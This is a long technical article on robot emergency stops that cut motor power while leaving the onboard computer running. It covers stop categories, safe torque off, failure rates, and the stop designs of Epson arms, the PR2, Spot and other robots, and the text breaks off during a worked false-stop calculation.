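# Emergency shutdown of robots that cuts motor power and keeps the computer running

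## What an emergency stop switches off and what it leaves on

An emergency stop is a control, usually a red button, that a person operates to halt a machine's dangerous motion. In a robot, actuators, mostly electric motors, produce the motion, while an onboard computer handles perception, planning and control. The motors and computer usually share a battery or mains supply, but a designer can wire the button to cut power to the motors and leave the computer running. People can then read the stopped robot's logs, copy its memory, ask it questions or analyze its program.

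Reachy, a research robot with two arms and a wheeled base, has separate buttons for switching off different parts. According to Pollen Robotics' *Stop Reachy*, the emergency stop button cuts power to the motors, a button on the robot's back cuts power to the computer and USB-powered devices, and another button switches off the base. Someone who sees an arm swing towards a colleague needs only the emergency stop. Designers of recent robots differ on which wires that button should break, and their choice determines how much of the robot's working state survives the stop.

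### From the battery to the motors

*WiXus* (2026), a paper on a robot with wheeled legs, describes a very simple version of this arrangement. A 24-volt battery powers the computer through a power switch and a voltage converter, and the cameras connect to the computer's USB hubs. The same battery powers the motors through a relay, an electrically operated switch controlled by a wireless emergency stop. When the relay opens, the motors lose power and the computer's branch stays powered.

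Larger robots have more power branches. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracked rescue robot with two computers, laser scanners, cameras and a radio access point. A distribution board switches between two battery packs and an external supply, and supplies 5 and 12 volts to smaller components. A separate emergency-stop board is wired into the motors' supply lines, so it cuts power only to them. A microcontroller normally operates that board's switches, but buttons on the robot's arm interrupt the enabling signal by wire, so they still work if the microcontroller has failed.

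Unlike motors, brakes generally act when they lose power. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, that springs generally supply the braking force and that energy is needed to release it.

The motor drive is the electronics between the supply and each motor that turn supply power into the currents that produce torque. Its place in the circuit affects what an emergency stop switches off. *MEVIUS* (2024) presents a four-legged robot with one battery for the computer and others for the motors. Its servos take power for their motors and internal electronics at the same voltage, and the emergency stop cuts both. The computer stays on, but it can presumably no longer get joint positions from the servos because their electronics are off.

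Some designers put the switch before the point where power divides between the motors and the computer. *Levio* (Kyriazis, Refai and van der Kooij, 2026) describes a back-support exoskeleton built from a commercial spring-loaded device. A single contactor, a heavy-duty relay, sits just after the battery and supplies two motor branches and one computer branch. Pressing the emergency stop opens the contactor, which cuts power to both the motors and the small Raspberry Pi computer. This is a reasonable choice for a 7-kilogram device on a person who can stand unaided, and the design also called for joints that the wearer can move by hand when the power is off. However, any data the computer had not yet written to storage is lost.

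### Stop categories and safe torque off

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories by what happens to the actuators' power. Drive makers offer matching functions, which a companion standard defines. Werner and colleagues pair the categories with the functions as follows.

| Stop category | What happens to the actuators' power | Matching drive function |
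|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes at once, and the stop is uncontrolled | Safe torque off |
| 1 | It stays on for a controlled stop, then goes | Safe stop 1 |
| 2 | It stays on during and after a controlled stop | Safe stop 2 |

The stop categories apply to machine actuators. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for emergency stops, defines a machine actuator as the power mechanism that produces motion. The categories do not cover the computer, so a robot can perform a category 0 stop while every processor on board keeps running.

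Safe torque off prevents a drive from supplying power that could make the motor produce force. A contactor can do this by disconnecting the drive from the mains or the motor from the drive. The drive can also block its own pulses, which means it stops switching its power transistors in the timed pattern that creates the motor's rotating magnetic field. Werner and colleagues note that after a mains contactor opens, the motor cannot move again until the drive's internal circuit has recharged, and that the rush of current at each restart can wear the contacts. Pulse blocking avoids the wait because the drive stays powered.

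For the same reason, pulse blocking leaves dangerous voltage in place. A drive manual from ABB warns that safe torque off does not disconnect the drive's main and auxiliary circuits, so anyone working on the electrical parts must first isolate the drive from all voltage sources. The manual also warns that a drive whose control unit has no power cannot detect or store changes in the safe-torque-off circuit. Epson's *Safe Torque OFF (STO)*, by contrast, describes a function that opens a relay and disconnects the supply to the motors. A reader can therefore infer from the term "safe torque off" that torque has been removed, but cannot tell whether voltage remains.

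A motor that loses torque coasts before it stops, and Schneider Electric tells users to keep out of the zone of operation until it has stopped. Safe stop 1 addresses this by having the drive slow the motor under control before applying safe torque off. Epson's *Emergency Stop* describes this same sequence for the company's industrial robots when someone presses the button.

Safe stop 1 has a timed version and a safer, monitored version. In the timed version, the drive starts to brake and safe torque off follows after a fixed delay, but nothing checks the braking during that delay. A defective drive could let the motor keep running, or even speed it up, until the delay ends. The monitored version checks whether the motor is slowing as expected and removes torque as soon as it isn't. Werner and colleagues consider monitoring essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and could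 break loose if a faulty drive accelerated it.

Manufacturers do not use the stop categories consistently. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* defines category 2 as a stop that keeps drive power on, but it also describes the company's category 2 stops as either safe stop 1 or safe stop 2. The handbook assigns safe stop 1 to category 1. Checking whether the drives have power at the end of a stop is safer than relying on the category number.

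### Shutdowns, pauses and remote commands

ISO requires that a single human action start an emergency stop and that the stop override all other functions. The stop must stay in force until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. The person pressing the button must not have to think about the consequences first. This last condition makes the designer's job harder, because a stop that wipes an hour of work or drops a heavy load gives people a reason to hesitate.

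A normal shutdown serves a different purpose from an emergency stop and often follows a different order. Pollen Robotics tells Reachy's owners to shut down the computer from its dashboard first, and then press the emergency stop, the button on the back and the button on the base, so that the software can close its files before anything loses power. The emergency stop is also unsuitable for storing the robot, because a small converter that serves the stop circuit keeps drawing current. A full battery lasts a few days with the base left on and a few months with it off.

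A pause suspends motion that is meant to resume. The hand-held transmitter for Athena has a button for a "soft" stop that leaves the power on, as well as an emergency stop that cuts it. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), a paper on the disaster-response robot Momaro, describes an emergency stop that ends all active servo commands. By that description, it is closer to a pause than to a power cut. At its Urban Challenge for driverless cars, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, distinguished pausing a car from disabling it. The driver of a chase vehicle could pause a car by radio and let it continue later, or disable it, which killed the engine and required the team to recover the car.

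A remote disable command depends on a radio link, so designers must decide what the robot does when it receives no signal. For a later contest in underground courses, DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) required a radio receiver on every mobile robot heavier than half a kilogram, so that staff could enter the course safely after a run. The receiver raises the voltage on one pin but doesn't cut power itself. The robot's own electronics must monitor the pin and bring the robot to a safe halt within 30 seconds. The voltage stays raised until someone resets or restarts the receiver. If no stop command arrives, the robot keeps running, which makes sense underground, where robots routinely lose radio contact.

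Athena's emergency stop activates when none of its three radio links has received data for 300 milliseconds. Fabian and colleagues switched the stop state a thousand times in each of five settings. The mean delay was 8 milliseconds in plain view at 12 metres, and the worst was 268 milliseconds with only the slowest link in use. They timed the return of power, so the delays exclude the time voltage takes to drain after a cut.

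Engineers also distinguish an emergency stop, which ends motion, from an emergency off, which protects people against electric shock. IEC 60204-1 introduced the distinction in 2005, and Werner and colleagues note that practice does not yet fully follow it.

The popular term "kill switch" covers all of these controls, regardless of which parts lose power. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) objects that the term makes stopping sound like a matter of building a reliable switch, when somebody must also decide who may stop a system and on what evidence. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found that none fully specified what must be preserved after a stop or when operation may resume. Without such a rule, what a stopped robot preserves depends largely on how it is wired.

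### How engineers grade a stop

Machine builders grade a safety function mainly by its probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the other factors in the grade: how much redundancy the circuit has, how long each channel runs on average before a dangerous failure, what share of dangerous failures the diagnostics detect, and how well the channels resist being disabled together by a common cause. Under the standard ISO 13849-1, the grade is a performance level from a to e. Level e is the highest and requires a PFH below 10⁻⁷. A parallel standard uses safety integrity levels, of which 3 is the highest for machinery.

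The failure rates add up along the chain from the button to the part that removes the power:

PFH(total) = PFH(detection) + PFH(evaluation) + PFH(reaction)

Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design in which the emergency stop device contributes 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour and the safety controller with its input and output modules contributes 5.00 × 10⁻⁹. Together that is about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one dangerous failure in roughly 19,000 years of continuous running, not counting the two contactors that cut the power. Werner and colleagues warn that where up to twenty dangerous movements threaten the same spot, the summed failure rate may be too high to meet the safety level that the risk assessment requires.

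The onboard computer counts toward this sum only if the stop depends on it. A hard-wired button that opens a relay works without the computer, so an ordinary computer with no safety certificate can stay on without lowering the grade, provided it cannot close the relay again. The self-driving research vehicle in *OpenPodcar2* (2026) also has a relay that disconnects the traction motor whatever the onboard computer is doing, but firmware on a small controller board operates that relay, so an assessor would have to count the firmware.

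### Three end states

A stop leaves a robot with everything off, with its motors off and its computer on, or with its motors powered and holding position.

When everything is off, the only things that last are those that need neither power nor software: spring-applied brakes grip, the latched button stays down, and files on a disk or memory card remain. The robot loses the contents of volatile memory, such as RAM, including running programs and any log entries not yet saved. It also stops sensing and drops off the network. It may lose track of its exact position, which is why machinists who measure a workpiece halfway through a job need the drives to stay on.

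When an emergency stop cuts motor power but leaves the computer on, the brakes still hold by themselves, and volatile memory, logging, sensors and radio keep working for as long as the computer's supply lasts. The robot can no longer use its motors to resist gravity, so an arm without brakes sags and a walking robot falls. The robot also cannot back away from a person it has pinned, which is one reason ISO forbids an emergency stop to impair functions such as the release of trapped people. Under the same standard, a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece by magnetism, may have to stay powered, so the choice between cutting all power and cutting only some of it is older than robots with powerful computers.

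If the motors stay powered and hold their position, the robot keeps its memory and exact posture, and can resume motion from the same point. But holding that posture requires energy and working control. The drive function for this state, called safe operating stop, supplies enough energy for the motor to resist outside forces and monitors it for movement. If the motor moves too far, safe torque off follows, so a fault can cause some motion before the drive detects it. Werner and colleagues allow only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, so the robot cannot end the stop with its motors powered and holding. This is awkward for robots that need power to stay upright.

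### Where the idea came from

The practice of cutting motor power while leaving the computer on seems to have no founding text. It grew out of engineering work, and its early mentions are remarks in instructions and circuit descriptions. ROS Wiki's *PR2 run stops*, a tutorial last edited in December 2010, tells users of the PR2 research robot that all software keeps running after they press the button. *PAPRAS* (2023), on a plug-in robot arm, describes a circuit designed for this purpose, in which the 24-volt line to the arms runs through the emergency stop switch and a regulator that does not depend on the switch powers the computer.

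Four reasons recur for keeping the computer on:

- **Diagnosis:** an engineer can watch the program and the sensors at the moment of the fault instead of trying to reproduce it.
- **Evidence:** *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) argues that records of sensor inputs, actuator outputs and internal status help investigators discover why a robot caused an accident, and a live computer still holds whatever had not reached permanent storage.
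- **Quick restart:** the ROS Wiki tutorial gives easy recovery as the reason why nobody should hesitate to press the button.
- **Communication:** a robot with a working radio can still send its position, its camera images and its fault messages to people who cannot safely approach it.

There are also reasons to switch the computer off:

- **Battery hazard:** a computer that runs on needs a connected battery, which can still shock, burn or catch fire, although shutting down does not remove this danger, since slides from a *ROS + PR2 Training Workshop* warn that battery power stays live inside the PR2 even when the robot is off.
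- **Network access:** software on a motionless robot can still receive commands and act on other machines, a case of what Perez describes as a stop at one point that leaves the activity running elsewhere.
- **Altered evidence:** programs that keep running keep writing, and they may overwrite the very records that investigators want.

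## Factory arms and the PR2, where the motors stop and the computer stays on

A factory arm is well suited to losing motor power while its computer keeps running. Its base is bolted in place, so it cannot topple, and its computer usually sits in a separate cabinet called the controller. Epson's CX4, a six-jointed arm that weighs about 30 kilograms and reaches 67 centimetres, connects to its controller by cable, so the controller can cut power to the arm's motors while staying on itself.

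### An Epson arm from the button to the reset

Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* (2025) and Epson's *CX-A series Manual* (2026), which covers the CX4, together describe the stop in enough detail to follow it step by step:

1. Someone presses an emergency stop button. The controller accepts buttons on three circuits: a dedicated connector, a configurable safety input, and the teach pendant, the hand-held unit that people use to program the arm.
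2. The controller slows the arm with its motors. A safety board inside the controller monitors the speed of the tool as it slows.
3. Once the arm has stopped, a relay opens and disconnects the motors from their supply.
4. Electromagnetic brakes hold the joints. The CX4 has a brake on every joint, and nobody can push the arm by hand while they are on.
5. The controller stays on and shows "EP" on its display. If someone had opened a safety gate instead of pressing a button, it would show "SO".

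This is a monitored safe stop 1, so the relay opens early if the safety board detects abnormal deceleration or if the tool has not slowed to 1 millimetre per second within a set time. The brakes then have to stop an arm that is still moving.

To restart the arm, someone releases the button and clicks "Reset" in Epson's programming software. Epson's *Designing a Safe Robot System* says that people must only be able to restart the robot from outside the safety barriers, and that closing a gate alone must never restart it.

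### Why the arm brakes before it loses power

It may seem safer to cut the power the moment someone presses the button. An example with invented figures shows why it often isn't. Suppose a tool is moving at 2 metres per second. At a constant deceleration *a*, a tool moving at speed *v* stops after a distance of

d = v² / 2a

If the power is cut immediately, and friction and the brakes slow the tool at 5 m/s², it travels 0.4 metres before it stops. If the motors slow it at 10 m/s², it travels 0.2 metres. Only in the first case would it hit a person standing 30 centimetres away. An arm with strong brakes and weak motors, however, would stop sooner after an immediate cut.

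Speed affects the stopping distance more than either deceleration does, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. The CX4's tool can reach about 10 metres per second, five times the speed in the example, and at the same deceleration it would need 25 times the distance to stop. Epson therefore suggests a lower speed limit for users who need a shorter stopping distance.

Epson's manual for its RC90 controller describes the more abrupt method. The motor power goes off, and the arm is stopped by an electromagnetic brake and a dynamic brake, which uses the motor's windings to resist rotation. Epson warns that the arm may hit nearby equipment because it leaves its normal path as it stops. Braking under power does not fully solve this problem, and Epson's current design guide also tells builders to expect a different path during an emergency stop and to leave room for it.

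Epson publishes stopping times and distances for each joint, but they apply to tests that move one joint at a time. The real values depend on the load, the speed, the arm's posture and when the signal arrives. Epson therefore tells customers to stop their own program repeatedly at different moments and to design for the worst result. To allow for a single failure, they should add 500 milliseconds to the stopping time and assume that each joint keeps moving until it hits its mechanical stop. For the invented tool at 2 metres per second, half a second without braking would add one metre.

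Switching off the whole controller is a poor way to stop a moving arm. Epson warns that doing so can damage the reduction gears and shift the joints from their proper positions, and it asks owners to check for both after a power failure. Keeping the computer on during a stop therefore protects this arm as well as the data.

### Two contactors and their failure rates

The stop still depends on something that disconnects the motors. Epson rates its controller's safety functions at performance level d, one step below the top. The Siemens reference circuit that Ding and colleagues cite reaches level e. Its two contactors cut power without controlled braking, which is a category 0 stop.

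The two contactors are redundant, so if the contacts of one weld shut, the other can still break the circuit. The system monitors both so that a welded contactor can be detected before the other one fails too. According to Ding and colleagues, this monitoring detects at least 99% of the contactors' dangerous failures.

Under ISO 13849-1, the two contactors contribute 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The whole chain, including the button and the safety controller, comes to 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 15,500 years of continuous running. The contactors account for about a fifth of that total, and the safety controller and its input and output modules for about two thirds.

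The parallel standard, IEC 62061, gives different results for the same circuit, 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ for the contactors and 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ for the chain. That calculation conservatively assumes that a tenth of the failures disable both channels through a common cause. Both totals qualify for the highest grade, but the contactors' figure differs by a factor of five between the two methods, so such numbers are best read as orders of magnitude. They come from an application example Siemens published in 2023, so they don't apply to a machine with other components.

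### Gravity and the brakes

After the relay has opened, only the brakes and the friction in the gears resist gravity. Any gap between the loss of torque and the grip of the brake lets the load drop. In another invented example, a load falls freely for 0.1 seconds before the brake holds:

d = ½gt² = ½ × 9.8 × 0.1² ≈ 0.05 m

The load drops about 5 centimetres before the brake engages. It is then moving at about 1 metre per second, so it will travel a little further. With a gap of 0.2 seconds, it would drop 20 centimetres. Friction and motor inertia would usually make a geared arm fall more slowly, but a drop of 5 centimetres is enough to crush a finger.

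A controller can close the gap by engaging the brake while the motor still produces torque. In Mitsubishi Electric's sequence for its CR750 controllers, the arm slows until its commanded speed is zero, and then the controller locks the brake and blocks power to the motor.

Brakes wear out, however. Epson expects them to last about two years at 100 uses a day and tells owners not to press the emergency stop unnecessarily while the arm is moving. The relay may wear out first. Epson gives its life as about 20,000 operations, which 100 stops a day would use up in 200 days. For ordinary interruptions, Epson recommends a pause command, which leaves the motors powered and the brakes off. Its inspection schedule for the larger CX7 includes a daily check that the arm does not drop when the motors are off. Another controller manual, *Functions and Configuration*, warns that a worn brake or a broken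 timing belt can let an arm change posture after safe torque off.

Some arms have brakes only on the joints that need them most. The Meca500, a small six-jointed arm, has them on the three joints nearest its base. According to its *User Manual*, the wrist joints can move freely in an emergency stop, which reduces the risk of pinning someone's hand, but the tool may sink slowly under its own weight and cause an injury. The BenchBot, a laboratory robot, has a brake on its vertical axis. Agilent's *Stopping the robot motors* explains that the brake keeps the arm from falling after the joint motors lose power, but people can still push the arm sideways.

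An arm can still drop what it is carrying after it stops, so Epson tells designers to arrange the wiring and air lines so that the gripper keeps its hold when the power goes off.

### Freeing a trapped person

A brake that keeps an arm from falling can also keep it pressed against a person. Epson tells users of its CX-A series to press the emergency stop, release the brake on the relevant joint and move the arm by hand. An optional brake release unit allows this even if the controller is not running. Without that unit, someone has to release the emergency stop button, reset the controller and type a command with the joint's number.

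The software method lifts the emergency stop while a person is still trapped, and the arm may fall once the brake is off. Epson therefore wants the button kept within reach, so that someone can press it again to stop a falling arm, and recommends releasing one joint at a time.

Other makers also let users release the brakes through software. Hyundai Robotics' *Movement without drive power* describes a teach pendant menu that releases the brakes when the drive power is off. The document tells users to support the joint first, for example with a crane. Doosan Robotics' *Backdrive Mode* describes on-screen buttons that engage or release each joint's brake while the motors have no power.

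On such arms, rescuers use the computer to release the brakes. If the emergency stop also switched the computer off, they would have to restart it or find another way. This is a stronger reason to keep it on than convenience or preserving evidence.

Rescuers can move a Universal Robots arm without using the computer. Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power* explains that each joint brake contains a friction clutch that slips under enough force, so they can push or pull the arm hard until the joint moves. The company reserves this method for urgent emergencies and service, and tells people to move a joint no more than necessary and no more than 160 degrees.

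### What the controller records and runs

Some of Epson's stops happen automatically, for instance when the tool exceeds its speed limit. The controller then records the reason in its system history under event numbers 27 and 28, and the newer RC800 models also display an error number. The controller can also signal to other machines that the motors have no torque or that someone has pressed the emergency stop.

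Universal Robots' arms keep more detailed records. According to the company's *UR Log Viewer*, each robot automatically generates support files that contain its log files, programs and flight reports. An engineer can load a support file into the viewer, filter its messages by type (information, warning or error) and open the flight records. Anyone investigating a stop can therefore start with these files, provided they copy them before somebody changes the program or clears the logs.

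A controller may stop running the user's program even though it stays on. On an Epson arm, an emergency stop ends ordinary tasks, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Epson's *Special Tasks* explains that these tasks therefore can't monitor the whole system, so Epson provides a type called NoEmgAbort that keeps running through a stop. Epson recommends using a NoEmgAbort task to measure stopping distances by reading the joint positions and a timer while the arm comes to rest.

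Epson's *SPEL+ Command Use Condition List* bars these surviving tasks from commands such as Arc, which moves the tool along a curve, and Accel, which sets its acceleration. The controller can therefore keep measuring and reporting, but these tasks cannot start a movement. Epson still warns that careless use of the tasks may make the system less safe.

### The PR2's run stop

The PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, leaves more running than the Epson arm does. It has a run stop on its back and a portable wireless one. Pressing either puts the three circuit breakers that supply the motors into standby and the motor control boards into a safety lockout. The user's programs and the sensors keep running, and the encoders, which measure joint angles, keep counting if someone moves an arm by hand.

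The ROS Wiki tells users to treat the run stop as a pause button, while Epson asks people to use the emergency stop only in emergencies. The advice differs because the machines do different work. A factory arm may repeat fast movements for years, and each unnecessary stop wears its brakes and gears. A research robot runs untested programs beside the people who wrote them, so hesitating to press the button is the greater danger. A student whose program fails can press the PR2's button, inspect the program while it is still running, and continue a minute later.

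Users can also pose the robot with the run stop. They press it, move the arms by hand and restore the power, and the arms hold their new position. This works only because the PR2's designers dealt with a hazard created by leaving the computer on.

### What happens when the power returns

A position controller compares where a joint should be with where it is, and commands a torque that reduces the difference. In its simplest form:

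torque = k × (target angle − measured angle)

Suppose a joint is holding still at 10 degrees when someone presses the run stop and moves the arm until the joint is at 50 degrees. The software is still running and the target is still 10, so the controller computes a correction for an error of 40 degrees, but the motor has no power to carry it out. If power returned with the target unchanged, the arm would swing back towards its old position, possibly into the person who had just moved it. A controller that also adds up the error over time would be worse, because its command would grow for as long as the stop lasted.

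The PR2 avoids this by resetting its controllers. When the power returns, the motor control boards restart and every running controller receives a reset signal. The arm controller then takes the measured angle as its new target. In the example, the target and measured angles are now both 50 degrees, so the error is zero and the arm stays where the person left it.

That reset covers the controllers that hold the joints in place. A higher-level planning program may still be running and could presumably send a new movement command as soon as the power is back. ISO's rule that a reset must not start the machine therefore has to apply to the planning program too, and a user who uses the run stop to pause the robot should know what that program will do next.

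Stored commands can cause a similar problem in factory controllers. Epson's *Outputs Off by Emergency Stop and Reset Instruction* warns that a command issued just before an emergency stop can still execute after someone clears the stop. Epson recommends a setting that turns off all the controller's outputs when the stop occurs if they operate dangerous equipment. Agilent warns people to stay clear of one of its laboratory robots when someone enables the motors, because the arm might move.

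A remote operator controls the two arms of the avatar robot from the University of Bonn's NimbRo team by moving their own. After a safety stop, the operator's arms may be in a different position, so holding the robot's current position would leave the two mismatched. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system shows the operator a three-dimensional model of the arm while it restarts, then gradually moves the arm to match the operator's pose.

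### Where other laboratory robots make the cut

Maxwell, a hobbyist's mobile robot with one arm, has one of the simplest arrangements for dividing the power. Robot and Chisel's *Maxwell Gets an Emergency Stop* (2011) describes a latching button that carries all of the robot's 12-volt power. The small board that controls the servos draws power from the computer's USB port. Pressing the button stops every motor and servo, while the board keeps exchanging data with the computer.

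The da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research platform based on a surgical robot, has its electronics in several controller boxes. dVRK's *E-Stop* describes a safety chain, a single electrical loop that runs through all of them. If the loop breaks anywhere, every box loses motor power. The loop contains the emergency stop button and relays controlled by the computer, so the software can also cut the power. Because the button and relays are wired in series, the computer cannot restore power while the button is pressed.

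This protection depends on correct wiring. One generation of the boxes has two identical connectors, and a cable plugged in the wrong way round bypasses some of the safety relays. The motors may still run normally, so a user might not notice that part of the protection is missing.

Owners of Husarion's wheeled Panther robot can choose what the emergency stop does by setting small switches inside the robot, according to Husarion's *EMU Configuration*. By default, pressing the emergency button makes the motors brake the wheels and leaves the computer on. One switch makes the stop also cut the high-voltage supply for added equipment. Another makes the button turn off the whole robot immediately, and Husarion warns that the owner then has no control over it until it restarts.

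The NimbRo avatar has two emergency stops. A wireless one makes the arms and head hold their positions and cuts power to the wheeled base, so that a person can push the robot away. A button on the robot cuts the battery power, which shuts down the motors, the sensors and the control PC.

| Robot | What the emergency stop does | What stays on |
|---|---|---|
| PR2 | Disables all motors | Computers, sensors and joint encoders |
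| Maxwell | Cuts the 12-volt supply to motors and servos | Computer and servo control board |
| Reachy | Cuts the motors' supply | Computer, which has its own button |
| da Vinci Research Kit | Cuts motor power in all connected boxes | Control electronics and computer |
| Husarion Panther, default setting | Brakes the wheels with the motors | Computer and supply for added equipment |
| Husarion Panther, full power-off setting | Turns off the whole robot | Nothing |
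| NimbRo avatar, wireless stop | Holds the arms and head, cuts power to the base | Control PC, sensors and arm motors |
| NimbRo avatar, button on the robot | Cuts the battery power | Nothing |

Most of these robots keep the computer on but differ in how much control it has over the restart. With the Panther's default setting, a command from the built-in computer is enough to clear the stop once its cause is gone, and a user can send that command from a web page or a gamepad. A stricter setting also requires someone to reset the button on the robot first. In the least safe setting, the stop clears itself as soon as its cause is gone, so a robot whose program is still running could drive off when someone releases the button. The stricter setting seems the better choice wherever people work within reach of the robot.

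The Panther also guards against a computer that is on but no longer working. The computer constantly exchanges messages with the emergency unit. If the messages stop, the unit stops the motors and, by default, keeps them stopped until someone resets it. Without this check, a robot could continue its last movement after its software crashed.

Lenz and colleagues do not explain why the button on the NimbRo avatar also shuts down the control PC. Disconnecting the battery is simple, needs no software and cuts power to every motor at once, which makes it a reasonable last resort for a 140-kilogram robot that works among people. Shutting down the PC probably adds little delay, since the robot is working again in less than a minute when a separate watchdog device forces the PC to restart. But the PC loses the contents of its volatile memory, so a team that wanted to know why the robot had misbehaved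 would do better to use the wireless stop, if it was safe to leave the arms powered.

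## Spot, Digit and a robotaxi, which finish a movement before shutting down

When a factory arm loses motor power, its brakes hold it in place. A standing robot with legs uses its motors to balance, so it falls when they lose power. Some designers keep the motors running for a few more seconds so the robot can sit or kneel first. This resembles a category 1 stop, but sitting down is harder than slowing down because it requires a working computer with accurate information about what is under and around the robot.

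Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, weighs about 32 kilograms. Its software lets the operator choose whether the robot drops or sits down in an emergency stop.

### Check-ins and stop levels

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a program on the robot that allows motor power only while one or more outside programs keep checking in. Boston Dynamics calls these programs endpoints. One might run on the operator's tablet and another on a supervisor's laptop. Setting up the service takes three steps:

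1. Configuration: a program tells the robot exactly how many endpoints to expect and gives each one a role and a timeout, which is the longest silence allowed.
2. Registration: each endpoint signs up for one of those roles.
3. Check-in: each endpoint sends a message at regular intervals, with the stop level it wants and the answer to a challenge from the robot.

The challenge is a 64-bit number, and the correct answer is the same number with every bit flipped. An eight-bit challenge of 10110010, for example, would need the answer 01001101. Each reply from the robot contains a new challenge, so a program that has frozen and keeps resending its last message will give a wrong answer, which does not reset the timer. A correct answer shows that the link works in both directions and that the program is responding, but not that anyone is watching the robot.

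An endpoint can send one of three stop levels:

- CUT removes power from the actuators immediately.
- SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to stop and sit down before it loses actuator power.
- NONE allows the motors to have power but does not turn them on.

According to an interface file from Boston Dynamics (2022), the most restrictive level applies when endpoints disagree, so one endpoint can stop the robot while all the others send NONE. Boston Dynamics' client program *estop.py* (2023) sends CUT as soon as it registers an endpoint, and the motors then stay off until the program sends NONE.

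A new configuration erases all registrations, and the robot behaves as if it had received CUT. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that this can abruptly cut power to a robot whose motors are on, and advises developers to turn the motors off first.

In version 1.0 of its software, Spot lost motor power as soon as it missed a check-in. In version 1.1, Boston Dynamics added a second timeout, so that the first makes the robot start to sit and the second cuts the power. If a developer sets only the first, the second typically follows 3 to 4 seconds later. The power goes off whether or not the robot has finished sitting, so a fault in the movement cannot keep the motors on indefinitely.

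The operator can also cut motor power immediately from the tablet. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide*, written for version 2.0, tells operators to use this emergency stop unless the robot is on stairs or somewhere else where its collapse would do more harm than letting it continue. This is sensible advice, but it requires the kind of judgement that ISO wants to spare operators. The on-screen stop also needs a second tap to confirm, which fits poorly with ISO's requirement of a single action, although operators can press a combination of buttons on the controller instead. Beilstein reported for the trade site Manufacturing.net that newer Spots also have a physical emergency stop button on the back.

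### Version 3.3 makes the service optional

Up to version 3.2, Spot's motors could not start unless somebody had set up the stop service. The configuration needed exactly one endpoint with a special role, and the robot's firmware checked communication with it. The developer could set that endpoint's timeout as high as 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, so the required check might not act in time to protect anyone.

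Since version 3.3, a configuration with no endpoints has been valid, and a program can run the robot without the service. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a newer program that handles lost links more flexibly. Developers write a policy that lists actions and the time without a check-in that triggers each one. In the company's example, the robot records an event after 10 seconds, starts walking back along its route after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off completely after 60.

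That example leaves the robot with its motors off and its computer on for about 35 seconds. If the link is still down, nobody can use it to copy the memory during that time. The final step then erases whatever the computer has not saved. A developer who values evidence more than battery charge could leave that step out.

The new service has separate actions for "motors off" and "motors and computers off", which suits staged shutdowns. But Spot can run without any policy. Registering an endpoint with the older service automatically creates a matching policy, which developers may delete. People working near a Spot with recent software can't assume that it will sit down when it loses contact, so they need to know which policies are active.

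According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*, version 3.3 also made Spot return one error when someone tries to restart the motors after an endpoint has lost contact, and a different one when they try while an emergency stop is active. An engineer can tell from the error whether to look for a radio problem or for a person who pressed a button.

### A lost radio link, second by second

According to the version 2.0 user guide, a Spot that loses contact with its controller sits after 3 seconds, and its motors turn off after 8. A Clearpath datasheet gives Spot's top speed as 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the robot keeps walking at that speed until the first timeout, then takes one second (an invented figure) to slow evenly to a halt.

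| Time since last contact | What the robot does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 seconds | Keeps walking | 4.8 metres |
| 3 to 4 seconds | Slows to a halt | 0.8 metres |
| 4 to 8 seconds | Sits, with its motors still on | None |
| 8 seconds | Loses motor power, while its computer stays on | None |

Spot covers 5.6 metres, 86% of it before the robot begins to react. Only a lower speed or a shorter timeout would reduce that distance much, because better brakes or a faster sitting movement would affect only the last 14%. Boston Dynamics tells people to stay at least 2 metres away, a distance the robot could cover in 1.25 seconds.

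This is close to a worst case. Boston Dynamics advises developers to send short-lived commands and keep repeating them, so that the robot stops soon after the commands stop. Spot also keeps trying to avoid obstacles, though the user guide warns that it can still hit people. A long command, such as a walk to a distant point, is more likely to carry Spot the whole distance.

The link may also fail between two check-ins. By default, the client program checks in every third of the timeout, which is once a second for a 3-second timeout. If the link fails just before a check-in, nearly a second of the timeout has already passed. The robot then starts to sit about 2 seconds after the failure, having covered 3.2 metres in that time.

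The user guide warns that a Spot that loses its signal on stairs or a slope may slide or fall when it tries to sit, even though sitting is meant to prevent a fall. A later interface file, Boston Dynamics' *robot_state.proto* (2022), lets the robot report whether the ground beneath it would make sitting or powering off unstable. According to the same file, if a Spot with an arm loses its signal while gripping an object, the arm puts itself away still holding the object, stops where it is, or lets go, depending on how the software has labelled the object. A wrong label could make it drop something heavy or fragile.

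Spot moves further before shutting down if it walks back to regain a lost signal. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* warns that this can take the robot unexpected distances without supervision, which can endanger anyone nearby. It advises operators to set the maximum distance and the stop timeout as low as possible. In the example policy, the robot loses motor power 10 seconds after starting back, which is long enough to travel 16 metres at top speed.

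### Longer timeouts and false stops

A very short timeout would make Spot sit down whenever the radio lost a few messages. Another invented example shows the cost of each choice. Suppose an endpoint checks in once a second, and 1% of the messages fail at random. With a timeout of 2.5 seconds, two failures in a row are enough to trigger a stop. The expected number of false stops per hour is roughly

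3,600 × 0.01² = 0.36

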